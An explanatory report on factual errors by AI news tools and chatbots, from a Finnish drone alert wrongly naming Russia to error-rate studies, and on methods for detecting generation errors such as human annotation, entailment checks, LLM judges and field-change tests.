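A learned association is a plausible cause. Recent news about drones and airspace violations near Finland often mentions Russia, so a language model could give "Russia" a high probability in an alert about such an event, regardless of the release's content. Neither editor's explanation establishes this. The tool might instead have mixed up the release with another email, or it might have been instructed to name the country responsible, which would have encouraged a guess. A developer could investigate by running the same release many times,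 then changing the crash location to Portugal and checking whether the alerts still mention Russia.

The two false stories show that checking failed in two newsrooms, but they are not independent evidence about the model because they had the same source. Both papers also wrote at first that someone had brought the drones down, when they had fallen on their own. The Finnish words for "brought down" ("pudotettu") and "fallen" ("pudonneet") are similar, and it is unclear whether the tool or a journalist made the mistake.

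In June, Finland's press council ruled against both papers. According to Demokraatti's *JSN* (2026), the council considered it serious that they had published a false claim from an AI tool without checking the original source, and found that they had given up their journalistic decision-making power. The council cleared *Aamulehti*, another Sanoma paper, which had received the story through the group's internal exchange and removed the claim about Russia before publication.

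### How often do AI assistants get the news wrong?

Several organisations have measured how often AI assistants make particular kinds of mistakes, which a single false alert can't show. These assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, that can search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. The task resembles news summarisation, except that the assistant also chooses its sources.

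The newest figures come from the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes how the firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven assistants for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The startup Forum AI tested eight chatbots on election questions, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, a second-hand account of a Japan Times article.

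For a broader study of news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from real audiences, in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

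| Test | What counted as a problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October 2026, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026, how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 40% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
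| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |

These figures differ so much partly because the tests used different questions and definitions. In the EBU study, an answer with correct facts but a link that didn't support them could count towards the 45 per cent without counting towards the 20 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy and then missing context, which affected 14 per cent. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, three times the rate of the next assistant, but all four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22 per cent.

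The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the sourcing figures may not apply to ordinary questions. The raters also worked for organisations with an interest in the result. The EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services (EBU, 2025).

The American figures are also disputed. NPR reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results.

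The BBC's part of the research provides the best evidence of change over time. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but with samples of 362 and 237 answers, that difference could be due to chance. The second round also used free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of some. The 2026 election tests don't repeat the EBU's questions, so they can't show whether the assistants have improved since then.

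### Errors about facts that change

For this subject, the differences between questions matter more than the overall error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing, for some of the questions answered worst and best in the EBU study.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
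| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

Each question had about 90 answers, so the gap between 47 and 9 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The errors were therefore systematic, but their cause is harder to determine. A death toll changes from day to day, so many conflicting figures remain online, while a question about a trade war calls for judgement as well as facts.

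Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Other answers named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. When a user asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results instead of those from the election held a month before the question.

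Outdated answers can have different causes. In May 2025, Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. This fits the experiments in which a model's memory overrode its input. In another case, the source itself was outdated. Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Filtering search results by date might fix the vaccine answer but not the one about Trump.

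Some mistakes seem to involve familiar associations rather than old facts. According to Forum AI, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November, as the deadline to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. The model may have given the election date because it probably appears much more often than the application deadline in text about the election, but nobody has tested this explanation.

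### The same questions every day

A tester has to repeat the same question to separate systematic errors from random ones. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact did this for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually correct.

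Several models changed their answer to a question about when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others 2022, the year of its previous title. Several chatbots also mentioned an outdated rate for payments to asylum seekers, £8.86 a week, which £9.95 had replaced in June 2025. Some answers from Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current.

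Daily repetition is still an imperfect test, because the web pages a chatbot finds can change overnight. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over. The mistake could have come from the model's memory, an old page or both.

One error came from a calculation. Asked how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini gave 12,210 on 4 August. Full Fact worked out that it had started from the total to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July:

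14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who checked only the arithmetic and whether both original numbers were genuine would miss the error.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries attributed errors to news organisations that had not made them. The feature, part of the Apple Intelligence set of AI tools, condenses several notifications from one app into a line or two. In December 2024, the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. A summary of New York Times alerts reported that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

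More errors followed in January 2025. One summary stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship after he had won his semi-final but before he had played the final.

In both the Netanyahu and Littler summaries, the model replaced an intermediate step (a warrant or a semi-final win) with the outcome that often follows it. The model may have learned these sequences from news text and completed them when given only a few words. Or it may have misread the news alerts, which are short and leave out background. Two examples that people noticed and shared are not enough to show which explanation is right or to estimate an error rate.

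Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were AI summaries. Later in January it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back as an option later in 2025, with a warning that they might change the meaning of the original headlines but no indication of which summaries did.

### ESPN and Alex Morgan's last match

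A report can leave out the main news even when every statement in it is true. In September 2024, the American sports broadcaster ESPN began publishing AI-written recaps of National Women's Soccer League matches. One of the first covered San Diego Wave's defeat by North Carolina Courage on 8 September but didn't mention that it was the final match of Alex Morgan's career. Morgan had won two World Cups with the United States, and her farewell was the main reason many people were interested in the game.

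The model may have learned from ordinary match reports to focus on the score and the goals. It is equally likely that its input had fields for goals and substitutions but none for a player's retirement, in which case the recap was faithful to its data. ESPN had said a human editor would review each recap, but an editor who checked only the facts in the text would have found no errors.

The remedy depends on why the report omitted the farewell. If the input didn't mention it, ESPN could add a field for special circumstances and have an editor fill it in before the match. If the input did mention it and the model left it out, the instructions would have to require the report to include such information.

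### What each incident is evidence of

These cases differ in how much they reveal about generalisation. Measuring errors across many outputs can show that certain inputs cause more of them, while a single error can only suggest a mechanism. A failure of human checking explains how an error reached readers but not why the model made it.

| Case | Type of evidence | Possible cause of the model's error |
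|---|---|---|
| EBU study, questions about changing events | Pattern measured over many answers | Old memory, old sources or conflicting reports |
| Outdated asylum payment in Full Fact's test | Pattern over repeated questions | Old memory or old sources |
| Russia in the Finnish alert | Single error | Association between drones and Russia |
| Apple's Netanyahu and Littler summaries | Two single errors | Completion of a familiar sequence |
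| ESPN's recap | Single omission | Missing field or habits learned from ordinary reports |
| Publication of the Finnish claim | Failure of human checking | Not applicable |

Many well-known newsroom scandals fit none of the rows about model errors. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is Press Gazette's running list of them. Its entries for September 2026 include a media company that published AI-written articles under the names of invented writers, and a supposed art therapist whom news outlets had quoted more than 30 times. Another entry describes a website that put a reporter's name on a story she had not written. These are serious failures of honesty or editing, but they provide little evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar input.

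Invented quotes can be harder to classify. The New York Times attributed a sentence to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views. On its own, this case shows that nobody checked the quote against a recording or transcript. But the EBU study found significant problems with quotes in 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that included them, so models alter people's words repeatedly. In one answer, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

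That pattern doesn't show that unusual inputs cause the errors. A model could rewrite quotes from ordinary articles just as often, since paraphrasing is a normal part of summarising. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often models rewrite quotes from different kinds of article.

### Why corrections undercount systematic errors

Newspapers usually correct the story that someone complained about. They rarely have a reason to search for other stories with the same error, particularly if they think the first was an isolated mistake.

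Suppose a system makes the same mistake in 50 stories, and each has a 2 per cent chance of attracting a complaint that leads to a correction. The expected number of corrections is one. If the complaints are independent, the chance of no correction at all is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

and the chance of no more than one is about 74 per cent. The most likely public record of a fault that affected 50 stories is therefore a single correction or nothing.

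Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Apple's false report about Mangione contradicted a story that millions were following, but few readers would question a wrong deadline for postal ballots. Plausible errors are even less likely to attract complaints. If both drones had turned out to be Russian, the papers would have had no reason to correct their stories. Omissions like ESPN's rarely lead to corrections either, because there is no false sentence to replace.

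Chatbot answers and notification summaries leave even less of a record, since often only one person sees them. The evidence can also disappear. In a separate trial in 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some of the chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, so a researcher who first asked then would have missed the error.

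Published corrections also tend to omit details needed to identify the cause of an error, such as the input, the prompt and the model version. A publisher could make corrections more useful by recording these details internally and searching for other stories with similar inputs.

### What newsrooms changed

After the drone story, *Helsingin Sanomat* sent the tool for a technical review, and *Ilta-Sanomat* said it was trying to prevent anything similar from happening again. In *IS:n ja HS:n toimituksissa perustyö jäi tekemättä, kun tekoäly loihti drooneista venäläisiä*, Rämö (2026) criticised both responses as vague. Gannett had gone further in 2023, when it paused its use of LedeAI.

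Other organisations rely on general rules. MTV Uutiset requires people to make all publication decisions and holds AI-assisted work to the same standards as other journalism. The Financial Times by default forbids using generative AI to write articles for publication. The company with the invented writers told the news site Futurism that editors now review and approve AI-assisted articles, but Futurism reported that the company's sites still seemed to publish fully AI-generated ones.

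*Helsingin Sanomat* already had a rule that someone must check everything, so such a rule is not enough. Rämö argues that people stop checking when they repeatedly review AI output and rarely find a serious mistake. This is her opinion, not an experimental finding, but systematic errors make the problem worse. An editor who has read hundreds of correct alerts about company appointments and roadworks might reasonably conclude that the tool is reliable, but those alerts are little evidence of how it will handle a drone crash near the Russian border.

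Review should therefore depend on the content of the alert as well as the tool's past record. A newsroom could require a second person to open the original release whenever an alert names a country, a suspect or a cause of death. The tool could also show the release beside its summary and highlight any name that appears only in the summary, such as "Russia" in the Finnish case.

Editors would still have to pay attention to such a check, so newsrooms would need to keep the number of warnings manageable. To decide which alerts need the most care, they could save every wrong alert with its release, including those an editor catches before publication. *Aamulehti*'s correction would belong in that record even though its readers never saw the error.

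## How are errors found by checking a text against its data?

To check a text, a person or program splits it into separate claims, looks for the data behind each one, and marks any claim that is wrong or unsupported. A last look through the data shows what the text has left out. Here is a faulty report on the Herons' game, in which Ortiz scored 27 points and Quinn 22:

"Lena Ortiz led the Harwick Herons to a 98–91 win over the Dunmore Foxes with 22 points. It was their third win in a row."

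| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Herons beat the Foxes | 98 points against 91 | Supported |
| The score was 98–91 | The same score | Supported |
| Ortiz led the Herons | No other Herons player | Supported if the record includes the top scorer |
| Ortiz scored 22 points | 27 points for Ortiz | Wrong |
| The Herons have won three in a row | Nothing about earlier games | Unsupported |
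| None | Quinn's 22 points and the date | Missing |

The number 22 occurs in the record, but it belongs to Quinn. A program that only searched the data for each number in the text would therefore accept the false claim.

### Marking errors by hand

The error counts for basketball reports come from a procedure that Thomson and Reiter designed in 2020. Three people separately read each report, highlight the words that are wrong, assign each error to a type, and give a correction if they can.

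Thomson and Reiter recruited these annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Applicants first had to find at least 70 per cent of the errors that the researchers had already marked in a report. Of the 18 people who attempted this, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work. The remaining three, all men who regularly watched or played basketball, annotated all the reports. Crowd workers would probably not be suitable for a technical field such as medicine.

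The annotators could consult websites with statistics on each game, because their task was to find claims that were false in the real world. If the data mark Memphis as the home team but don't give the location, the claim that the game took place in Memphis goes beyond the data, but it is nearly always true and readers may want to know it. Checking claims against the real world also works when nobody knows exactly what data a system used, as with a model that searches the web.

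Its disadvantage is that lucky guesses pass, so a developer who wants to find them has to check the text against the input instead.

A researcher then merges the three sets of annotations and keeps an error if at least two people found it. Annotators often find the same problem but describe it differently. For example, if a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds when those figures belong to Solomon Hill, the sentence could be marked as having one wrong name or two wrong numbers. The rule is to use the description with the fewest errors, so this counts as one wrong name.

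The rule is harder to apply to worse sentences. Thomson and Reiter report that one sentence, which described a non-existent player called "Dwyane Dragic", had seven errors if it was about Goran Dragić but nine if it was about Lou Williams. Annotators also disagreed about basketball terms, such as whether a team's "frontcourt" was two players or three.

Each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a report of about 300 words. The total cost was about $30 per report, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. At $30 each, checking AP's 4,700 automated earnings stories in a quarter would cost about $141,000, so a publisher could realistically check only a sample.

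### How reliable are the annotators?

When most of the annotators agreed that something was an error, they usually agreed on its type as well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79). The most common disagreement was that one annotator had not marked an error, usually because they had missed it.

Thomson and colleagues later measured each annotator's recall (the share of errors on the final list that the annotator found) and precision (the share of the annotator's reported errors that were real). Recall ranged from 82 to 87 per cent and precision from 92 to 98 per cent. Any two annotators together found at least 95 per cent of the errors.

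The result for pairs is less impressive than it looks. An error was listed only if at least two of the three people found it, so any pair would include someone who had found it. Errors that only one person found, or that everyone missed, did not count against anyone.

In a fairer test, researchers planted 355 errors in 40 human-written reports by swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites. At least two annotators found 94 per cent of the errors. These errors were simple, though, and people probably miss more errors that depend on context or a calculation.

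Agreement between annotators also depends on how precisely they have to locate an error. Two annotators checked each text in *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of texts by language models with the errors marked. They agreed on 91.8 per cent of whole texts but only 78.8 per cent of the marked passages.

Many published evaluations don't provide enough information to judge their reliability. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed how researchers use human annotators to check for hallucinations. *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (Calò, 2026) reports that the survey found papers frequently omit the annotators' instructions, their pay, or how much they agreed with each other.

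### The 2021 accuracy task

To find cheaper methods, Thomson and Reiter organised a shared task in 2021. They gave the teams 60 annotated basketball reports for training and kept another 30 for testing. Each entry had to list the position and type of every error, and the organisers compared these lists with the human annotations.

Four teams took part. Thomson and Reiter describe the best results as encouraging, but all three automatic entries had trouble detecting errors involving a wrong calculation or inference. Their designs explain some of what they missed.

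| Team | How it checked a report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | Wrote true sentences from the data by rule, selected those most similar to the sentence under test, and had a language model compare them | Checked one sentence at a time, so it missed errors that depend on the rest of the report |
| Eurecom | Extracted claims and looked up each one in the game data | Covered only numbers and simple words such as "defeated" |
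| National Institute of Japanese Literature | Used rules for names and words, and a classifier to work out what each number referred to | Relied partly on human-written reports of the same games, which a publisher would not have |

The first of these would miss a sentence that is true on its own but implies that a player belongs to the wrong team. For example, "Mara Quinn added 22 points" is true, but right after a sentence about the Herons, it suggests that she plays for them.

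### Word overlap and fact extraction

BLEU doesn't check facts; it counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference, such as "The Harwick Herons beat the Dunmore Foxes 98–91".

| Text | Words also in the reference | Pairs of neighbouring words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "The Harwick Herons beat the Dunmore Foxes 98–81" (false) | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| "Dunmore lost 98–91 to Harwick" (true) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

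Thomson and colleagues advise against using BLEU or similar scores to measure accuracy on complex data. There are many correct ways to report a basketball game, and a reference is only one of them.

PARENT reduces this problem by also comparing the text with the data. But its simplest version measures a phrase's support by whether its words occur in the table, without checking whether they belong together. For example, "Quinn scored 27 points for the Herons" is false, even though Quinn, 27, points and Herons are all in the record.

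Fact extraction checks which values belong together. Wiseman and colleagues' extraction network, known as relation generation (RG), turns "Ortiz scored 22 points" into a record such as "Ortiz, points, 22", which a program can look up in the data. Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version on 21 reports in which annotators had found 418 errors.

| Type of error | Share of errors that RG found | Share of RG's reported errors that were real |
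|---|---|---|
| Number | 34% | 57% |
| Name | 39% | 76% |
| Word, context, not checkable or other | 0% | – |

By these figures, RG found only about a quarter of all the errors. It can check a fact only when the text and the data present it in the same form, so it can check "30 points" but not "double-double". It also missed a false half-time score because the records gave points only by quarter.

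High RG scores can therefore be misleading. RG precision is the share of extracted facts that match the data, so a false claim that the network fails to extract does not lower it. Thomson and colleagues note that the 2019 and 2020 basketball systems both had RG precision above 87 per cent, although their reports averaged 19 and 17 errors respectively.

### Does one statement follow from another?

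An entailment model estimates whether a second statement follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither. To apply it to data, a developer can use a template to turn each fact into a plain sentence, such as "Lena Ortiz scored 27 points", and run the check in both directions. If the text doesn't follow from the facts, it contains added or changed information. If a fact doesn't follow from the text, the text omits it.

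Let D be all the data and T the text. If D contains only Ortiz's 27 points and Quinn's 22, the possible results are:

| Does T follow from D? | Does D follow from T? | Example of T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Ortiz scored 27 and Quinn 22" | Faithful and complete |
| Yes | No | "Ortiz scored 27" | Omission |
| No | Yes | "Ortiz scored 27 and Quinn 22 before a sold-out crowd" | Addition |
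| No | No | "Ortiz scored 27 before a sold-out crowd" | Omission and addition |
| No, D contradicts T | No | "Ortiz scored 22 and Quinn 22" | False statement |

This method works well on short texts, with an accuracy of over 90 per cent on E2E's restaurant descriptions. A good full-length basketball report leaves out most of the data, so a developer can check it only for additions unless they specify in advance which facts it should include.

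*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that entailment models catch some inconsistencies that word overlap misses, but may still give a high score to a fluent sentence with a small change, such as a wrong name. It also found that training generation models on the task brought their texts closer to the human references without necessarily reducing factual errors.

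Conclusions drawn from several facts are also difficult to check. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, consider both trained metrics and LLM judges to have limited reliability, especially on inferences. To verify "Ortiz led the Herons", for instance, a model has to choose which statistics count and compare her with every team-mate. Eida and colleagues used code to check claims with "all" and "most". Code gets the arithmetic right, but the result is correct only if the code defines the claim's terms correctly.

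### A logical test for people and models

van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, examined the existing classifications of hallucination and omission and proposed a version based on logic. The attraction is that each type of error has an exact definition, so annotators need not rely on their own idea of what counts as a hallucination.

Calò applied such a framework to several kinds of data, with both people and language models as annotators. People reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the kind of data. The models showed potential for the task, and using them would allow many more texts to be annotated.

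This result makes it harder to treat human judgement as the standard for every automatic method. People who know basketball are good at spotting a wrong score, but judging exactly what follows from a sentence takes a different skill. If Ortiz scored 27 points, "Ortiz scored more than 20 points" is strictly an omission because a reader can't recover the 27 from it, even though it sounds like an acceptable summary. Calò concludes that the framework can feasibly be used on real data but is not straightforward to apply.

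### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the data, the text and a description of what counts as an error. It either scores the text or marks each faulty passage and explains what is wrong. Marked passages are more useful to an editor, who can check a highlighted number much faster than a score of 4 out of 5.

*FreshTab* (2025) used this method for texts about tables. Crowd workers highlighted words that were incorrect, misleading, not checkable or otherwise faulty, and Llama 3.3 70B did the same with nearly identical instructions. Similar instructions make the model's annotations easier to compare with people's, but the two may still differ. Language models that mark errors in text agree only moderately with skilled annotators, but they make mistakes about as often as skilled crowd workers and cost far less.

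In the GEM 2024 task, Sedoc and colleagues paid less than $60 for three commercial models to score 11,520 texts each. That is less than one cent per score, compared with $30 to check one basketball report by hand. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the GEM texts were much shorter and the models gave scores instead of locating errors.

The judges mostly ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but they gave higher scores, often the maximum of 7, which separated the systems less clearly. Across the English results, a system tied with another in the statistical test 89 times on the judges' scores and 73 times on the human scores.

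False facts in the input also affected the judges' scores less than people's. For "no additions", people's average score for SaarLST was 0.55 points lower on counterfactual inputs than on factual ones, while the judges' average was 0.20 points lower. The judges may have missed errors, or people may have marked texts down because the facts were strange. Such scores are therefore useful for comparing systems, but not for deciding whether a text is accurate enough to publish.

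### Judges prefer text they find likely

A language model gives every sentence a probability, and this can affect its verdict. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on texts from WebNLG that people had already rated. For each text they calculated

L = log P(text | data, instructions)

U = judge's score − human score

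after putting the two sets of scores on the same scale. L is high when the model finds the text likely, and U is positive when the judge is more generous than people. The bias score is the rank correlation between L and U. It is 0 if likelihood makes no difference, and 1 if the judge's generosity always increases with likelihood.

| What the judge rated | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
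| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All five together | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Both judges overrated likely texts on every criterion. Relevance and data coverage, which require a comparison with the input, had the highest bias scores. This is worrying for fact-checking, since the likelihood of a sentence's wording doesn't establish whether the sentence is true.

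Some of the correlation may come from length. A longer text usually has a lower total probability, so a judge that preferred short texts would also get a positive bias score. Both models are several generations old, and the size of the bias may differ in current judges.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues chose eight texts on which the judge had been especially biased and put them in its prompt as examples, along with their human scores. The overall bias fell from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias, but its correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The examples take up space in the prompt, so the method is less suitable for long records and reports.

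### When a judge shares the generator's shortcut

Suppose a generator has learned the home-team shortcut and writes "the hosts won" about a game that the visitors won 98–91. A judge trained on similar text will also assign that phrase a high probability. If the judge relies on that probability instead of comparing the two scores, it will approve the error.

Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that 50 reports contain an error and each judge misses 20 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss

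50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2

errors. If they share a shortcut and miss the same ones, ten will get through, and the agreement between the judges will make those reports look safer than they are.

The evidence that this happens is indirect. Likelihood bias shows that familiarity can influence a judge's score, but not that the judge approves a particular generator's errors. Ohi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models seemed to favour their own answers. They suggest that likelihood might explain this, since a model assigns high likelihood to its own answers, but they did not test that explanation.

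In the GEM results, the judges generally ranked DCU-NLG-PBN, a fine-tuned Mistral model, higher for grammar and fluency than people did. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that its texts may have resembled material the judges had seen before. But these rankings concerned style, and the judges could have been right.

RG is an older example of a checker that shares a weakness with generators. Its network was trained on the same basketball reports as the generators, and neither could handle half-time scores reliably, probably because the records did not contain them. The shared weakness is therefore not proof that they learned the same shortcut.

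None of these experiments directly tested whether judges share a generator's shortcuts. A direct test could start with a generator that has a known shortcut, such as the one that wrote about the highest attendance whenever a formula contained certain column names. Researchers could mix its errors with equally serious random ones and give both to several judges. If judges related to the generator approved more of the shortcut errors than unrelated judges did, but not more of the random ones, a shared shortcut would be the best explanation.

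Developers can still reduce the risk by using judges from different companies, as Song and colleagues did. In *FreshTab*, a Llama model judged texts written by four models, one of which was also a Llama.

Using another company's model only partly solves the problem, because different models may learn from much of the same web text. Ohi and colleagues could not access GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they used Llama 2's as an approximation and still detected a strong bias in GPT-3.5. This suggests that the two models assign high probability to similar sentences. For simple facts such as the winner, a developer can avoid the problem by having code compare the scores, because the code's result does not depend on how natural the sentence sounds.

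## Which tests show that an error is systematic, and why does model confidence miss it?

To tell whether an error is systematic, a developer has to check many reports against their data and compare the error rates for different kinds of input. Checking a single report can show that a sentence is wrong, but not whether the next report of the same kind will be wrong too.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 basketball reports, 30 of which contain a false statement. We can group the reports by whether the game went to overtime.

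| Games | Reports | Faulty reports | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All others | 960 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

If overtime made no difference, only about one of the 40 overtime reports would be faulty, so chance can't explain 24.

Small groups are less conclusive. If the true error rate is 3 per cent for every kind of report, a group of five reports still has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty report, which would give an observed error rate of 20 per cent or more. A developer who compares 20 such groups should expect about three to look bad by chance. A suspicious group therefore needs a second test on new reports of the same kind.

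### Choosing the groups

Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, made 80 test sets for the GEM benchmark. Some were subsets of the ordinary test data, some contained altered inputs, and others contained new material. They used these sets to test four sizes of mT5, a multilingual model from Google.

On WebNLG in English, the models' outputs became steadily less similar to the reference texts, on average, as the input grew from one triple to seven. On Czech restaurant descriptions, input size had no consistent effect. On ToTTo, the models did better on tables about men than on tables about women, and worse on tables about African Americans than on tables about Americans in general. Grouping the ToTTo results only by table size would have shown no pattern.

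These scores measure similarity to a reference, so they don't count errors. The groups may also differ in other ways, which Mille and colleagues warn could affect their comparisons. For example, tables about men might contain more sports results.

### Changing one field

In a field-change test, the developer changes one value in each record, keeps the rest the same, generates the text again and compares it with the original. The text should change wherever it depends on that value and nowhere else.

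If the developer changes the Foxes' score in the Herons' game from 91 to 101, the final score and the winner should change, but Ortiz should still have 27 points and Quinn 22.

| New text | Result |
|---|---|
| "The Foxes beat the Herons 101–98, with Quinn scoring 22 points and Ortiz 27" | Correct |
| "The Herons beat the Foxes 98–101, with Ortiz scoring 27 points and Quinn 22" | Missed change: the winner |
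| "The Foxes beat the Herons 101–98, with Quinn scoring 32 points and Ortiz 27" | Unwanted change: Quinn's points |

This gives two failure rates. If N is the number of altered records, M the number of texts with a missed change and U the number with an unwanted change, then

missed-change rate = M / N

unwanted-change rate = U / N

A text with both faults counts towards both rates.

Suppose the developer alters 200 scores, and 18 of the resulting texts (9 per cent) miss a change while eight (4 per cent) contain an unwanted one. Suppose also that 50 of the alterations reverse the winner, and that 15 of the 18 missed changes are among them. The missed-change rate is then 30 per cent when the winner changes and 2 per cent when it doesn't, which suggests that the generator isn't comparing the scores reliably.

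Some changes may be random, so the developer should also run some unaltered records twice. If the two texts differ in their facts for 3 per cent of these records, random variation probably accounts for most of the 4 per cent rate of unwanted changes.

These tests have to compare the facts in the outputs, because a model can reword a sentence without making it false. Mille and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in adapting such tests from classification. Adding "not" to a review should reverse a classifier's label, but a text generator has many correct outputs, so there is no single expected change in wording.

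The altered record must also make sense. Changing only the final score creates a contradiction if the record still lists the old points for each quarter. Mille and colleagues replaced numbers in WebNLG with random ones of the same format, so that 54 could become any number from 0 to 100. By the same rule, the year 1961 could become 8400, and a system might then fail because the date is strange.

In another test, Mille and colleagues shuffled the facts in the input, which shouldn't affect what the text says. The models' scores fell. Their output also used a larger vocabulary and overlapped less with the input, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models may have been ignoring some of the input.

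### Testing on data that are too new to memorise

A model can pass a test because it has memorised the test data, so developers also need records that are newer than its training data. Mille and colleagues collected news articles about Covid-19 to test summarisation models whose training data predated the pandemic. Scores were almost 40 per cent lower than on the ordinary test sets. But the articles also covered a new subject, so the drop doesn't show how much memorisation had raised the scores on the ordinary sets.

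*FreshTab* separates the two effects better. It compared Wikipedia tables collected from February to May 2025, after the tested models' training data ended, with an older set that the models could have seen. One new set had the same mix of subjects as the old one, including 73 sports tables out of 100. Another was divided equally among sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

An automatic checker, TAPEX, gave most models lower scores on the new tables. But human annotators found fewer errors on the new tables than on the old ones when the mix of subjects was the same. They found more errors on the balanced set, so a table's subject seems to have mattered more than its age. TAPEX scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human judgements, so the lower scores are weak evidence of a real decline.

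The models made fewer errors on the new tables, but they also wrote simpler statements about them, such as "France is in qualifying group D", so the lower count doesn't prove that they handled those tables better. Errors on the old tables often involved exact values, while on the new ones the models also misread the layout. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, although the table listed only the awards for *Bird*.

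Even a test set built from fresh data may also contain text that a model has trained on. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that later models may train on a published test set, and that newly published text may be a copy of something older. One of the new articles in *FreshTab* was a translation of an existing article in another language.

### Probability, agreement and semantic entropy

Grouping and field-change tests require many reports. It would take less work if a model's own confidence could identify bad reports. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, but this can be low just because a fact can be phrased in several good ways. "The Herons won" and "Harwick took the game" divide the probability between them, even if every likely wording gives the win to the same team.

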